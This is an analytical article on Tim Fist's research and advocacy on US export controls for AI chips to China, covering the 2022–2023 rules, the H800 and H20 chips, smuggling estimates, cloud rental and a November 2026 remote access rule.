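# Tim Fist on US AI chip export controls and the AI Diffusion Rule

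## Tim Fist and the October 2022 and 2023 chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of AI chips, the processors that companies use in data centres to train and run AI models. It does this through export controls, legal rules that forbid sending an item abroad or require a licence for it. The controls are meant to limit China's compute, the processing power it has available for AI. Analysts still disagree about how well they work, and Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, has taken part in that debate since 2023. He supports the controls, and in much of his writing about them he criticises the US government for being slow to update and enforce them.

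Fist is from Australia, where he earned degrees in aerospace engineering and political science. He worked as a machine learning engineer and then led strategy at Fathom Radiant, an AI hardware company, according to *Tim Fist*, his biography at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He then became a fellow at CNAS. He is now Director of Emerging Technology Policy at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a nonpartisan research organisation for innovation policy, and IFP's *Tim Fist* also lists him as an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS. He was still at IFP in August 2026, when he and his colleague Saif Khan published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*.

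### The October 2022 rule and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Until 2022 it mostly restricted Chinese chip firms one at a time, by adding companies such as Huawei to a list of buyers that American suppliers need a licence to serve. The Biden administration then added limits that apply to an entire technology and country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). BIS also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software.

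The rule of 7 October 2022 covered chipmaking equipment as well as chips. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Interconnect speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reported that officials meant to block Nvidia's A100 and its forthcoming H100, and to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a much slower chip from 2017 (Allen 2025, *DeepSeek*). He said they assumed that a new chip designed to stay under one of the limits would take years to develop. Nvidia did it faster by modifying its existing chips. It builds spare circuitry into its chips so that a small manufacturing defect does not ruin them, and it can disable parts of a finished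 chip by blowing fuses. It used the fuses to slow the A100's interconnect, left the processing power alone, and sold the result to China as the A800. In March 2023, five months after the rule, Nvidia announced the H800, the corresponding version of the H100.

Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022. In June 2023, with Nvidia's A800 and H800 both on sale, Fist and his co-authors wrote in Foreign Policy (2023) that the October 2022 rule had "attempted to ban" Chinese purchases of advanced AI chips using fixed performance thresholds. BIS changed the limits in October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China in the year to the end of that month, though it gave no separate figure for the A800 and H800.

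### The October 2023 rule

On 17 October 2023 BIS removed the interconnect limit. This brought the H800 under the controls, because Nvidia had left its processing power above the remaining limit. BIS then had to deal with the next workaround, buying weaker chips in larger numbers. According to analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), officials probably wanted to lower the processing threshold from 4,800 to 1,600, but that change alone would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming cards.

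BIS solved this with a second measure, performance density, which is the chip's processing score divided by the area of its logic circuits in square millimetres. Newer manufacturing processes fit more computing into less space, so density separates modern, efficient chips from old ones. The thresholds for data-centre chips going to China are as follows.

| Processing score | Performance density | Requirement |
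|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | Full licence, which BIS refuses in most cases |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Full licence, which BIS refuses in most cases |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Expedited licence |
| 1,600 or more, below 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Expedited licence |
| Anything lower | | None under these limits |

A chip with a score of exactly 1,600 therefore needs a full licence if its logic circuits cover about 270 square millimetres or less. It needs an expedited licence if they cover more than that but no more than 500 square millimetres, and no licence if they cover more than 500. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres need only an expedited licence, and only if they score 4,800 or more. BIS also extended the controls to 43 more countries and to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

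Four days before the rule came out, *Biden Eyes Adding AI Chip Curbs to Chinese Companies Abroad*, a Reuters report by Alper and Freifeld (2023), quoted Fist on a different gap. He said Chinese users could "completely legally access the same chips" by renting them from cloud companies. In *What to Know About U.S. Curbs on AI Chip Exports to China*, Henshall (2023) reported for *Time* that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had told reporters to expect updates at least once a year. Nvidia had taken less than half a year to bring out the H800 after the October 2022 controls.

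### The February 2024 comment

BIS invited public comment on the new rule, and in February 2024 CNAS published a response from its experts, *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR*. Its web page has no byline, but the writers cite an earlier paper by Fist and Erich Grunewald as their own, so those two probably wrote the comments, perhaps with Michael Aird, who wrote a related paper with Grunewald. The writers said they spoke for themselves and not for their employers.

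They first asked for a stated strategy. BIS had listed the Chinese capabilities it wanted to restrict: military modernisation, high-tech surveillance, weapons of mass destruction, and advanced weapons such as autonomous combat systems. Their central point was that this list covers very different kinds of AI, and that chip controls suit some far better than others. A developer needs thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips to train a leading general-purpose model at reasonable cost. It is hard to supply that many chips secretly, so enforcement is feasible. A specialised model for writing code, predicting protein sequences or steering a robot might need tens or hundreds of chips, which smugglers could plausibly deliver. Developers can also train some such models fairly cheaply on gaming cards that BIS does not control.

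Fist and Grunewald wanted BIS to decide what it was trying to prevent, and then align its rules on chipmaking equipment, chips, supercomputers, cloud services and AI models with that goal. Their reasoning suggests that large general-purpose models are the realistic target for chip controls. They also concede a good deal to sceptics, since several of the military uses on BIS's list may never need a large model.

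The remaining requests were for BIS to group countries by the risk that buyers there would divert chips to China, set up a registry of chips, and inspect chips at random. They came with a warning that no definition would cleanly separate data-centre chips from consumer ones, a distinction the October 2023 rule depends on.

### The DeepSeek testimony

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Both were free to download, and the company's chatbot went to the top of the app stores. Some Americans called this a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. On 8 April 2025 Fist (2025) told a House science committee hearing that the analogy was "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading". Sputnik was a leap in capability, whereas DeepSeek's best work matched American models from the middle of 2024. The Soviet Union built its technology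 at home and kept it closed, while DeepSeek gave its models away, ran them on Nvidia chips and used an architecture that Google researchers had invented.

Fist estimated that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading American developers. He based this on a single comparison. DeepSeek's V3 performed about as well on standard tests as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the US company Anthropic that had reportedly finished training eight months earlier. At the same hearing, Allen gave a broadly consistent assessment, judging DeepSeek's January models to be level with the best American models of summer 2024.

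Fist was less convincing on cost. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing to train V3, which Fist estimated was about a tenth of the cost of equivalent American models from eight months before. He argued that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about fourfold every year anyway, so V3 "wasn't too far off" the trend. But at that rate, costs would fall only about two and a half times in eight months, not ten. Allen noted that the $5.6 million excludes the hundreds of experiments before the final run. That weakens comparisons with American companies' total budgets, but Fist compared one training run with another, so the gap remains. Allen acknowledged that DeepSeek's engineers had made real advances in efficiency.

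Whether V3 counts against the controls depends largely on which chips were used to train it. DeepSeek said it used H800s, which Nvidia had sold legally. Allen found this credible for V3 because many of its engineering improvements suit chips with a slow interconnect, though he left open whether the company also had some smuggled H100s. If DeepSeek's account is right, V3 is evidence of what a good laboratory could do with the chips that the October 2022 rule let through, but poor evidence of what it could have done without them. A critic can fairly add that the slow interconnect gave DeepSeek's engineers a reason to look for those improvements.

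Fist concluded that Washington should keep the controls and repair them. He called them the main, and perhaps the only, obstacle to China reaching parity with the United States in AI, and quoted DeepSeek's founder, who had said that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. The remark is good evidence that the controls hurt, but it does not show that they are the only obstacle. For that stronger claim, Fist cited IFP's *An Action Plan for American Leadership in AI* (2025), of which he was the lead author. The plan contains the same sentence, in an appeal for more money for BIS, and gives no separate evidence for it.

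### Late action and the proposed technical team

A week after the hearing, IFP published *The H20 Problem*, which it lists among Fist's publications. The paper gives two examples of harm from delay. In the first, nearly seven months passed between the announcement of the H800 and the order to stop selling it. In the second, news of planned controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers package with AI chips, leaked nearly six months before the controls took effect in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

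DeepSeek's success surprised Washington, even though the company had published its research openly and its reliance on American chips was no secret. Huawei's 2023 smartphone had also come as a surprise, because its processor showed that Chinese factories could make more advanced chips than US policymakers had realised. As a remedy, Fist proposed in his testimony a technical team inside government that would predict what unreleased models could do, interpret the specifications of foreign chips, combine intelligence reports with information from American developers, and advise on the technical limits in export controls. He wanted people who had worked on the largest models, and noted that they are often in their twenties, while the median federal scientist or engineer is over 45. He suggested placing the team at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, for instance in its AI Safety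 Institute, because it can hire flexibly and pays relatively well.

Such a team might well have prevented the first mistake with the H800. Someone familiar with how Nvidia finishes its chips could have told BIS that a version for China would take months rather than years. Expertise would have helped less with what followed. According to Allen, officials understood the problem three months before Nvidia announced the H800, but they did not issue the new rule until October. The memory stockpile also resulted from a leak and a long wait. These were failures of procedure, and an advisory team could not have made BIS publish a rule sooner.

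### The case against the controls

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, rejects the chip controls outright. Its May 2025 paper, *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, called them largely a failure "since day one". ITIF argues that chip designers need worldwide sales to pay for their next products, so losing China weakens the American firms the policy is supposed to keep ahead. It also argues that the controls give Chinese companies a reason to replace American suppliers and a protected market in which to do so. Huawei moved production to mainland China after it was cut off from its Taiwanese manufacturer. ITIF cited analysts who expected Huawei's next chip to match the H100 at 60 to 70 per cent of the cost. ITIF would keep the limits on chipmaking equipment because it thinks equipment is easier to control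 than chips.

Another objection is historical. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) is a scholarly article on CoCom, the body through which Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. It finds that CoCom's controls kept expanding, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. The controls also failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. The increase from two destinations in the October 2022 rules to 45 in the October 2023 rules fits the pattern of expansion.

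Fist accepts part of the economic case against broad bans. In the March 2025 action plan, he and his colleagues wrote that such bans could make American firms less competitive in the short term and push supply chains away from US technology in the long term. He proposed better-designed controls that would treat chips with security features more lightly.

The claim that the controls created China's drive for self-sufficiency is weaker. Beijing adopted its national chip policy in 2014, eight years before the first of these rules, and ITIF's article lists state investment funds from 2014 and 2019. The controls may still have hastened the effort, but later production figures do not suggest it has closed the gap. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), another paper on Fist's list, put China's output of AI chips at 1 to 4 per cent of America's in 2025 and forecast 1 to 2 per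 cent for 2026. David Feith told a Senate committee in June 2026 that Huawei's newest chip still trailed the H100. Feith (2026) put Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best. IFP and Feith both favour restrictions, and Feith drew on IFP's production estimates, so their findings are not independent. Still, the forecast of Huawei's performance that ITIF relied on looks too optimistic.

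In September 2026, CSIS published a more moderate criticism, Wessner's *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026). It concluded that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommended targeted restrictions alongside sustained investment in US innovation. Fist had made much the same point to Congress seventeen months earlier, saying that export controls "aren't a way to avoid competing altogether". Most of his recommendations concerned research, energy and the recruitment of scientists. He and Wessner differ on how much the delay is worth. If a lead of several months at the frontier has great military or economic value, a policy that only delays China may be justified, but neither Fist's testimony nor ITIF's article includes an estimate of that value.

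The eight-month gap Fist cited in 2025 was between two models that newer ones have since replaced, so it no longer describes the current gap. The general size of the lag has held up better. In April 2026, Kyle Chan told a House committee that China's top models were "several months or more" behind American ones. Chan attributed the shortage of compute at Chinese laboratories to both export controls and limited capital, which suggests that the controls are not the only obstacle.

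## Enforcement against chip smuggling and overseas cloud rental

A limit on chip sales works only if the barred buyer cannot get the same chip some other way. In June 2023, Fist described two workarounds in a Foreign Policy article with Lennart Heim of GovAI, an AI governance research group, and Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk and reprinted the article there that July. *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) cited press reports that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory and SenseTime, a facial recognition company on the US blacklist, had obtained banned components through intermediaries. iFlyTek, another blacklisted AI company, rented controlled Nvidia chips through the cloud, which was legal.

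They also cited a report that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China. That figure is a poor measure of smuggling because Chinese companies could buy A100s freely until October 2022. Four months later, Fist's best guess was that smugglers would bring in hundreds of chips in 2023, or possibly a few thousand.

### Random inspections

BIS relied mainly on checking buyers before it licensed a sale. The three writers thought this was too slow, since a smuggler can set up a shell company in days while investigators may need years to expose it. They proposed that sellers register every controlled chip with BIS by its factory-assigned identity number and report any resale, loss or destruction. BIS would then pick chips at random and require the registered owners to show that they still had them.

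Fist worked out the details with Erich Grunewald, a researcher on AI chip policy, in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), published that October. BIS would not have to find every smuggled chip, because training a leading model takes thousands of them. Suppose there are *S* controlled chips in the world and smugglers have taken *N*. A chip picked at random is still with its owner with probability 1 − *N*/*S*, so the chance that *n* inspections all miss is (1 − *N*/*S*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To have probability *p* of catching at least one missing chip, BIS needs

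*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

If 10,000 of a million chips had been smuggled, BIS would need to inspect 229 chips at random to have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the smuggled ones. Maintaining that confidence in every six-month period would take about 460 inspections a year, rising to roughly 5,000 once the world's stock reached ten million chips. Owners could send the selected chips to American commercial offices abroad, with too little notice to retrieve any from China. Data centres already replace faulty chips far more often than they would need to remove chips for inspection.

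The June article estimated the cost at under $5 million a year. By October the estimate had risen to $10–12 million, mostly for salaries, though a pilot could cost less than $1 million. The higher estimate was only about 5 per cent of BIS's budget.

The registry and inspections were one of four recommendations in the October paper. Fist and Grunewald also wanted a licence or reporting requirement for large exports. BIS would normally approve these exports if the seller had screened the customer, for instance by visiting its data centre. They suggested that the United States help governments in Southeast Asia and elsewhere run their own checks, since BIS had carried out only about 1,000 worldwide in 2021, across all types of goods. They also asked Congress to give BIS about $57 million more a year, mostly to modernise its tools. They aimed to limit smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a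 year, well below what a single AI laboratory needs.

### How many chips reached China in 2024

In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist concluded in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers had gone far beyond that. Two of their four lines of evidence give reasons to expect smuggling but don't measure it. Chinese traders have a long record of evading American controls, and shipped $570 million of US chips to Russia in 2022 despite sanctions. Chinese developers also badly want American hardware. Only two of 22 notable models developed solely in China had been trained on Chinese chips.

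The direct evidence came from journalists and online shops. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling. In the case that Grunewald and Fist describe most fully, taken from The Information, a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address, and rented space in a local data centre to hold the chips in case Nvidia staff came to inspect them. The chips went to China some weeks later. In a separate case, Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million.

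For the fourth line of evidence, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, those offering complete servers reported an average of about 1,200 chips, and those offering single cards reported about 400. Applying those averages to every listing gives a total of about 100,000 chips. They called the data patchy and probably unreliable, since some listings may be fake and the largest deals are unlikely to appear on a public website.

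They then built a probabilistic model covering two smuggling routes. The model draws a value for each unknown quantity from a plausible range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times to get a spread of totals.

| Route | Quantity | Range in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Shell companies buying from resellers | Sellers in China | 38 to 150 |
| | Chips per seller per month | 17 to 1,000 |
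| Cloud companies acting as fronts | Number of fronts | 1 to 10 |
| | Chips ordered by each per year | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| | Share sent on to China | 40 to 99 per cent |

The model assigns a 75 per cent chance that only the shell-company route was in use in 2024, a 20 per cent chance that both were, and a 5 per cent chance that the whole framework is wrong. The resulting estimate of smuggled chips ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips made up about a tenth of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

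The median depends heavily on how much each seller sells. News reports suggested an average of about 200 chips per seller per year, and reporters had counted about 70 sellers, which gives 14,000 chips, a tenth of the median. Grunewald and Fist used the reported average as the bottom of their range and went up to 1,000 a month, because the press had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Those orders are a reasonable argument for a high upper limit, and reporters may well have missed the best-hidden operations, but the middle of the range still rests on judgement. Grunewald and Fist also warned that they had modelled the ways smuggling could succeed and had probably understated its difficulties. The evidence is good that smugglers moved more than ten thousand chips in 2024, but much weaker for any particular figure above that. They go too far when they write that the reporting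 strongly suggests at least 100,000.

The inspections proposed in 2023 could have narrowed the range of smuggling estimates. If ten million chips were registered worldwide, 5,000 random checks would find about 70 chips missing if smugglers had taken 140,000, and about five if they had taken 10,000.

BIS never had the staff to detect chip smuggling by ordinary means. According to Grunewald and Fist, it had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly only two Mandarin speakers as of May 2024. Its 2024 enforcement budget for all goods and countries was $55 million. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million from just three reported deals. Exporters had little reason to look closely, since the law imposes criminal penalties only for wilful violations. Nvidia told reporters that it required customers and partners to obey the controls,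 and that illicit trade would burden its business.

The two authors supported the White House's request to raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million. They also wanted rewards for whistleblowers, help from the intelligence agencies, stricter checks by chip companies, and a requirement to report transfers of more than 100 chips. They no longer proposed random physical inspections because they now thought one-off manual checks were too easy to fool. They preferred software that lets a chip's owner prove roughly where it is. The rented room in Malaysia supports their doubts about manual checks, although the 2023 scheme might have caught that buyer once the chips had left.

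### Why renting a chip was not an export

Better policing of shipments does not address cloud rental, because the chips never go to China. CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (May 2023) and its second part (June 2023) explain the legal position. Fist was probably a co-author, since CNAS, where he was then a fellow, lists the first part as its own commentary.

BIS held that a cloud company renting out computing power provides a service, whereas the regulations cover only physical items, software and technology. A Chinese company could therefore train a model on H100s in Virginia without anyone exporting anything. BIS's one remaining legal tool was its power over "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States. BIS can forbid them to support certain activities, even when no controlled item changes hands.

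The writers considered two options for BIS. It could stop US persons from renting advanced chips to anyone in China, or it could stop American cloud companies from serving Chinese military, security and intelligence users, whatever chips those users wanted. Congress had given BIS clear authority for the second, narrower option in December 2022, but BIS had not yet written it into the regulations.

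CSET advised against the general ban mainly because customers could get round it. If a French company ran a data centre in Indonesia and no Americans took part in the sale, the US would have no authority over it. Other foreign companies could take Americans off their China sales teams. American firms would then lose business without Chinese customers losing computing power. Cloud companies also had no duty to find out who or where their customers were, which weakened the narrower option too. CSET added that it is nearly impossible to be sure that any Chinese company is purely commercial.

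After the October 2023 rule, CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* repeated the advice. The rule already covered chips sold to Chinese-owned data centres abroad, which CSET considered the most worrying channel. CSET argued that few Chinese companies were likely to need American clouds while the gap between the chips available inside and outside China was fairly small. It also warned that a ban would push customers towards foreign suppliers and speed up China's own efforts, and that Washington would lose its view of what Chinese developers were doing. The argument about the gap no longer held by mid-2025, when Grunewald and Fist estimated that the best banned chip was about seven times as good for training as the best one China could legally import.

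Fist published a similar position in 2023 with Heim and Schneider. They called a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers a mistake and noted that a cloud company can still control how a customer uses a rented chip. They wanted "know your customer" checks like those at banks, with the strictest screening for anyone renting thousands of controlled chips at once. If Chinese cloud companies with data centres abroad refused to cooperate, the United States could restrict chip shipments to them. In December 2023, *Lawmakers Hear Support for Expanding Authority to Control China's Access to AI* (Baksh, 2023) quoted Fist as supporting "vast powers to control the cloud", but only for use in particular cases.

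The US government did little about cloud rental for the next two and a half years. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used A100s and H100s through an American cloud service. Cloud companies were still not legally required to verify their customers. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that its licence requirement covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they are, but this concerned buying chips, not renting them (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The same month, Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) argued that a government determined to keep China from frontier AI would eventually have to restrict cloud access in some form.

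### Megaspeed and the November 2026 rule

The restriction came during a scandal involving Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that buys from Nvidia. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), citing The Hill, reported that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after acknowledging an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. A headline in The Information linked the relationship to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. House Democrats have asked for records of a diversion investigation in Singapore, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled the investigation. The $7 billion should not be added to the smuggling estimates, because the headline does not show how many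 of the sales were illegal.

Four days after the resignation, BIS released a remote access rule that took effect on 19 November. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal, although officials had been working on it for some time. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

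Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone sending controlled chips to an overseas data centre needs a licence if they know it will rent out a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined processing score of 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 each. The data centre itself needs a licence if it starts such rentals after the chips arrive. Controlled chips also now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers high-risk for diversion.

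| Proposals that Fist signed in 2023 | The November 2026 rule |
|---|---|
| A registry of exported chips, with random inspections | Neither is among the main measures; exporters report sales to American-owned buyers in the five countries |
| Licences or reports for large exports, normally approved if the seller screens the buyer | Licences for the five countries, except for American-owned buyers; sellers and data centres must check who owns their customers |
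| Help for Southeast Asian and other governments to run their own checks | Licences for four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, and possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion |
| Customer checks that become stricter as rentals grow | A licence requirement above a fixed threshold |
| No blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers | Case-by-case licences for large rentals to any Chinese company, with an exemption for commercial recommender systems |
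| Limits on chips for Chinese cloud companies abroad that refuse to cooperate | Limits on chips for any overseas data centre that rents heavily to Chinese companies |
| About $57 million more a year for BIS | None, since only Congress can provide it |

The rule is broader than what Fist proposed, but it uses a mechanism that he, Heim and Schneider had suggested as a fallback, which is to attach the condition to the chip instead of the rental service. This answers CSET's main objection from 2023, because a French data centre in Indonesia now needs American permission whether or not an American makes the sale. Chinese customers can still turn to Chinese chips, so the worry about speeding up China's own efforts remains.

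Enforcement will be harder than the legal design. The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows, and the Malaysian broker showed how easily a buyer can disguise itself. Inspectors have even less to see when a customer logs in remotely than when a server is missing. The threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a Chinese company might stay under it by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. Training one large model this way would be awkward because it needs a fast interconnect, but running existing models would be much less awkward. Officials will also have to determine whether a customer who claims to be running a recommender system for a shopping site is really doing so.

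Chips that never leave the United States appear to fall outside the rule, since nobody exports them. BIS's power over rental itself is still unclear. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, supports a bill that would resolve this, but warns that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

The rule burdens cloud companies, chip sellers and BIS. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they rent to Chinese customers from the rest. It also calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of past rentals contestable, which makes lawsuits more likely. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questioned the choice of countries and whether BIS has the capacity to enforce the rule. Case-by-case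 licensing requires staff, and in 2025 Grunewald and Fist described BIS as short-staffed. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February to obtain a licence, or they risk losing access to future chips.

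## The sale of H20 chips to China

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese companies after the October 2023 rule and sold it in China without a licence until April 2025, so they could get it without smugglers or foreign cloud companies. Lennart Heim, who had written with Fist about enforcement, said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that the H20 was the usual result of setting a threshold, because new chips then appear just below it.

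BIS's processing score is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 2,368, about 15 per cent of the H100's score and just below the 2,400 at which the expedited licence requirement starts for low-density chips. To avoid the licence requirement, a chip with the H20's score must also have a density below 3.2, which means its logic circuits must cover more than 740 square millimetres. The H20 meets this condition because it is a slowed-down version of a very large chip, the H200. Nvidia could also keep the H20's interconnect fast, at up to 900 gigabytes a second, because BIS had dropped the interconnect limit that led to the H800.

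BIS had set no limit on memory speed, which matters most for inference. A language model writes its answer a piece at a time, and for each piece the chip must read the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 has plenty of fast memory, and in November 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it was about 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference, though much worse at training.

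### Why inference became a reason for controls

In 2023 a good inference chip looked fairly harmless, because developers improved models mainly by training larger ones. By early 2025 inference had become part of making a model. Developers used existing models to write synthetic data for training new ones. They also relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model uses inference to attempt many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also gave better answers when they used more computing power to work through a question.

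Fist gave these reasons in a May 2025 interview with TBPN, a technology talk show, according to an automated summary, TBPN Digest's *Tim Fist on the Nvidia-China H20 chip saga* (2025). According to the same summary, he said Nvidia sold roughly a million H20s in China in 2024. In March 2025, ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* had noted that China's computing power is scattered across many sites, which hinders training one large model but matters much less for inference.

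### The $16 billion order and the supercomputer rule

In April 2025, The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s. Later that month, *The H20 Problem*, by Fist and perhaps others, argued that the government could stop the orders without a new rule, because the chips were probably going to a use that BIS already prohibited.

That prohibition is an end-use control. It bars the export of chips to China for use in a supercomputer, even if they are far weaker than the chips that need a licence because of their performance. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 200 petaflops, or 200,000 trillion calculations a second, on single-precision (32-bit) numbers in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A second threshold covers 64-bit numbers.

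The Institute for Progress put the H20's speed at 74 teraflops (74 trillion calculations a second), so about 2,700 chips reach the limit (200,000 ÷ 74). At $12,000 each, $16 billion buys about 1.33 million chips. The three companies would have had to divide them among at least 494 clusters to keep each cluster below the limit. American companies rarely build many small clusters when they can build a large one, and the institute assumed the same of Chinese companies.

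The 74-teraflop figure is open to challenge because it measures the H20's speed in TF32, an Nvidia format that runs faster by keeping fewer digits of each number. The chip reaches 44 teraflops on ordinary 32-bit numbers, which are the more natural reading of BIS's definition.

| | At 74 teraflops | At 44 teraflops |
|---|---|---|
| H20s that reach the supercomputer limit | about 2,700 | about 4,500 |
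| Clusters needed to keep 1.33 million H20s under it | 494 | 294 |
| Time to train Tencent's Hunyuan-Large on the largest permitted cluster | 4 to 9 months | 67 to 151 days |

The argument from the size of the order still holds after the correction, since 294 small clusters are hardly more plausible than 494. The space limit also makes little difference. In the standard rack layout that the paper describes, 2,700 H20s take up about 15,300 cubic feet, so 41,600 cubic feet would hold about 7,350, well over either threshold.

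The correction does more to weaken the claim that Tencent had already broken the rule. Tencent had published instructions for using H20s with Hunyuan-Large, a language model, but they covered only fine-tuning, the adjustment of a model after its main training. The paper estimated that if H20s were also used for the main training, a legal cluster would have needed 4 to 9 months, probably closer to 9. Because DeepSeek had trained V3, a model of similar size, in under two months, the paper concluded that Tencent had probably used a larger cluster. But with 4,500 chips, even the slow estimate falls to five months. The table's figures of 67 and 151 days come from a footnote in the paper that does not match its main text. Five months is slow for a company with Tencent's money, but it is believable, so the evidence of a past breach is suggestive at best.

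The legal argument is also in some tension with the policy argument. If the buyers wanted H20s for inference, they could have run a separate copy of a model on each small group of chips. BIS's notes to the definition describe a supercomputer as typically having thousands of closely coupled cores working in parallel, and a hall full of independent inference servers may not fit that description. A cluster used for large-scale reinforcement learning probably would. The size of the order was enough to justify an investigation but did not prove what the chips were for.

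The paper proposed two remedies. BIS could send Nvidia a "red flag" letter, requiring it to investigate how its customers meant to use the chips. Or it could send an "is-informed" letter, which tells an exporter that a sale is likely to break the rules. The paper recommended the second over the first because it would halt shipments at once.

### Limits on memory, and on quantity

For the longer term, the paper proposed two ways for BIS to control inference chips directly. BIS could restrict any data-centre chip packaged with the kind of high-bandwidth memory that already needed a licence when sold alone, but that a Chinese company could still get attached to an H20. Or it could instead limit memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its memory, as it already limited processing score and density. The first option is simpler because it uses existing definitions, while the second would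 let officials adjust a number as technology changes. Neither would distinguish inference used to build models from inference used to run a shopping assistant.

Fist's case also rested on how many chips China would get. The order of 1.33 million chips would have more than doubled China's stock of H20s. The paper called it over six times the size of Colossus, then the largest AI cluster in the world, with 200,000 chips. That comparison ignores how powerful the chips are, which the paper notes only in a footnote. The H20s in the order equal about 200,000 H100s, or one Colossus, by processing score, and about 1.6 million H100s by inference speed, if the 20 per cent estimate is right. On either measure, the number of chips makes up for the weakness of each one, and a limit on the performance of single chips does not prevent this.

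The paper's last argument was that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so manufacturing capacity used for H20s could have gone into better chips for American and allied buyers. Fist returned to the question of supply in March 2026, in a paper on when more chips for China mean fewer for the United States.

### The licence requirement and its reversal

Shortly after the paper appeared on 15 April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it H20 exports broke the supercomputer restrictions. The company now needed a licence to export the chips. Given the timing, officials had probably reached that view independently of the paper. Fist spoke to TBPN the next day. According to TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025), another automated summary, he called the control overdue.

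The halt lasted three months. On 14 July Nvidia said that the government would soon grant it licences for the H20, and AMD expected the same for a comparable chip, the MI308. The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* (2025) described this as one of several decisions in which Washington had begun to treat technology controls as something to trade in negotiations. The legal theory from April was still available, but the government had to be willing to use it. By December, Washington had approved H20 exports only in limited quantities.

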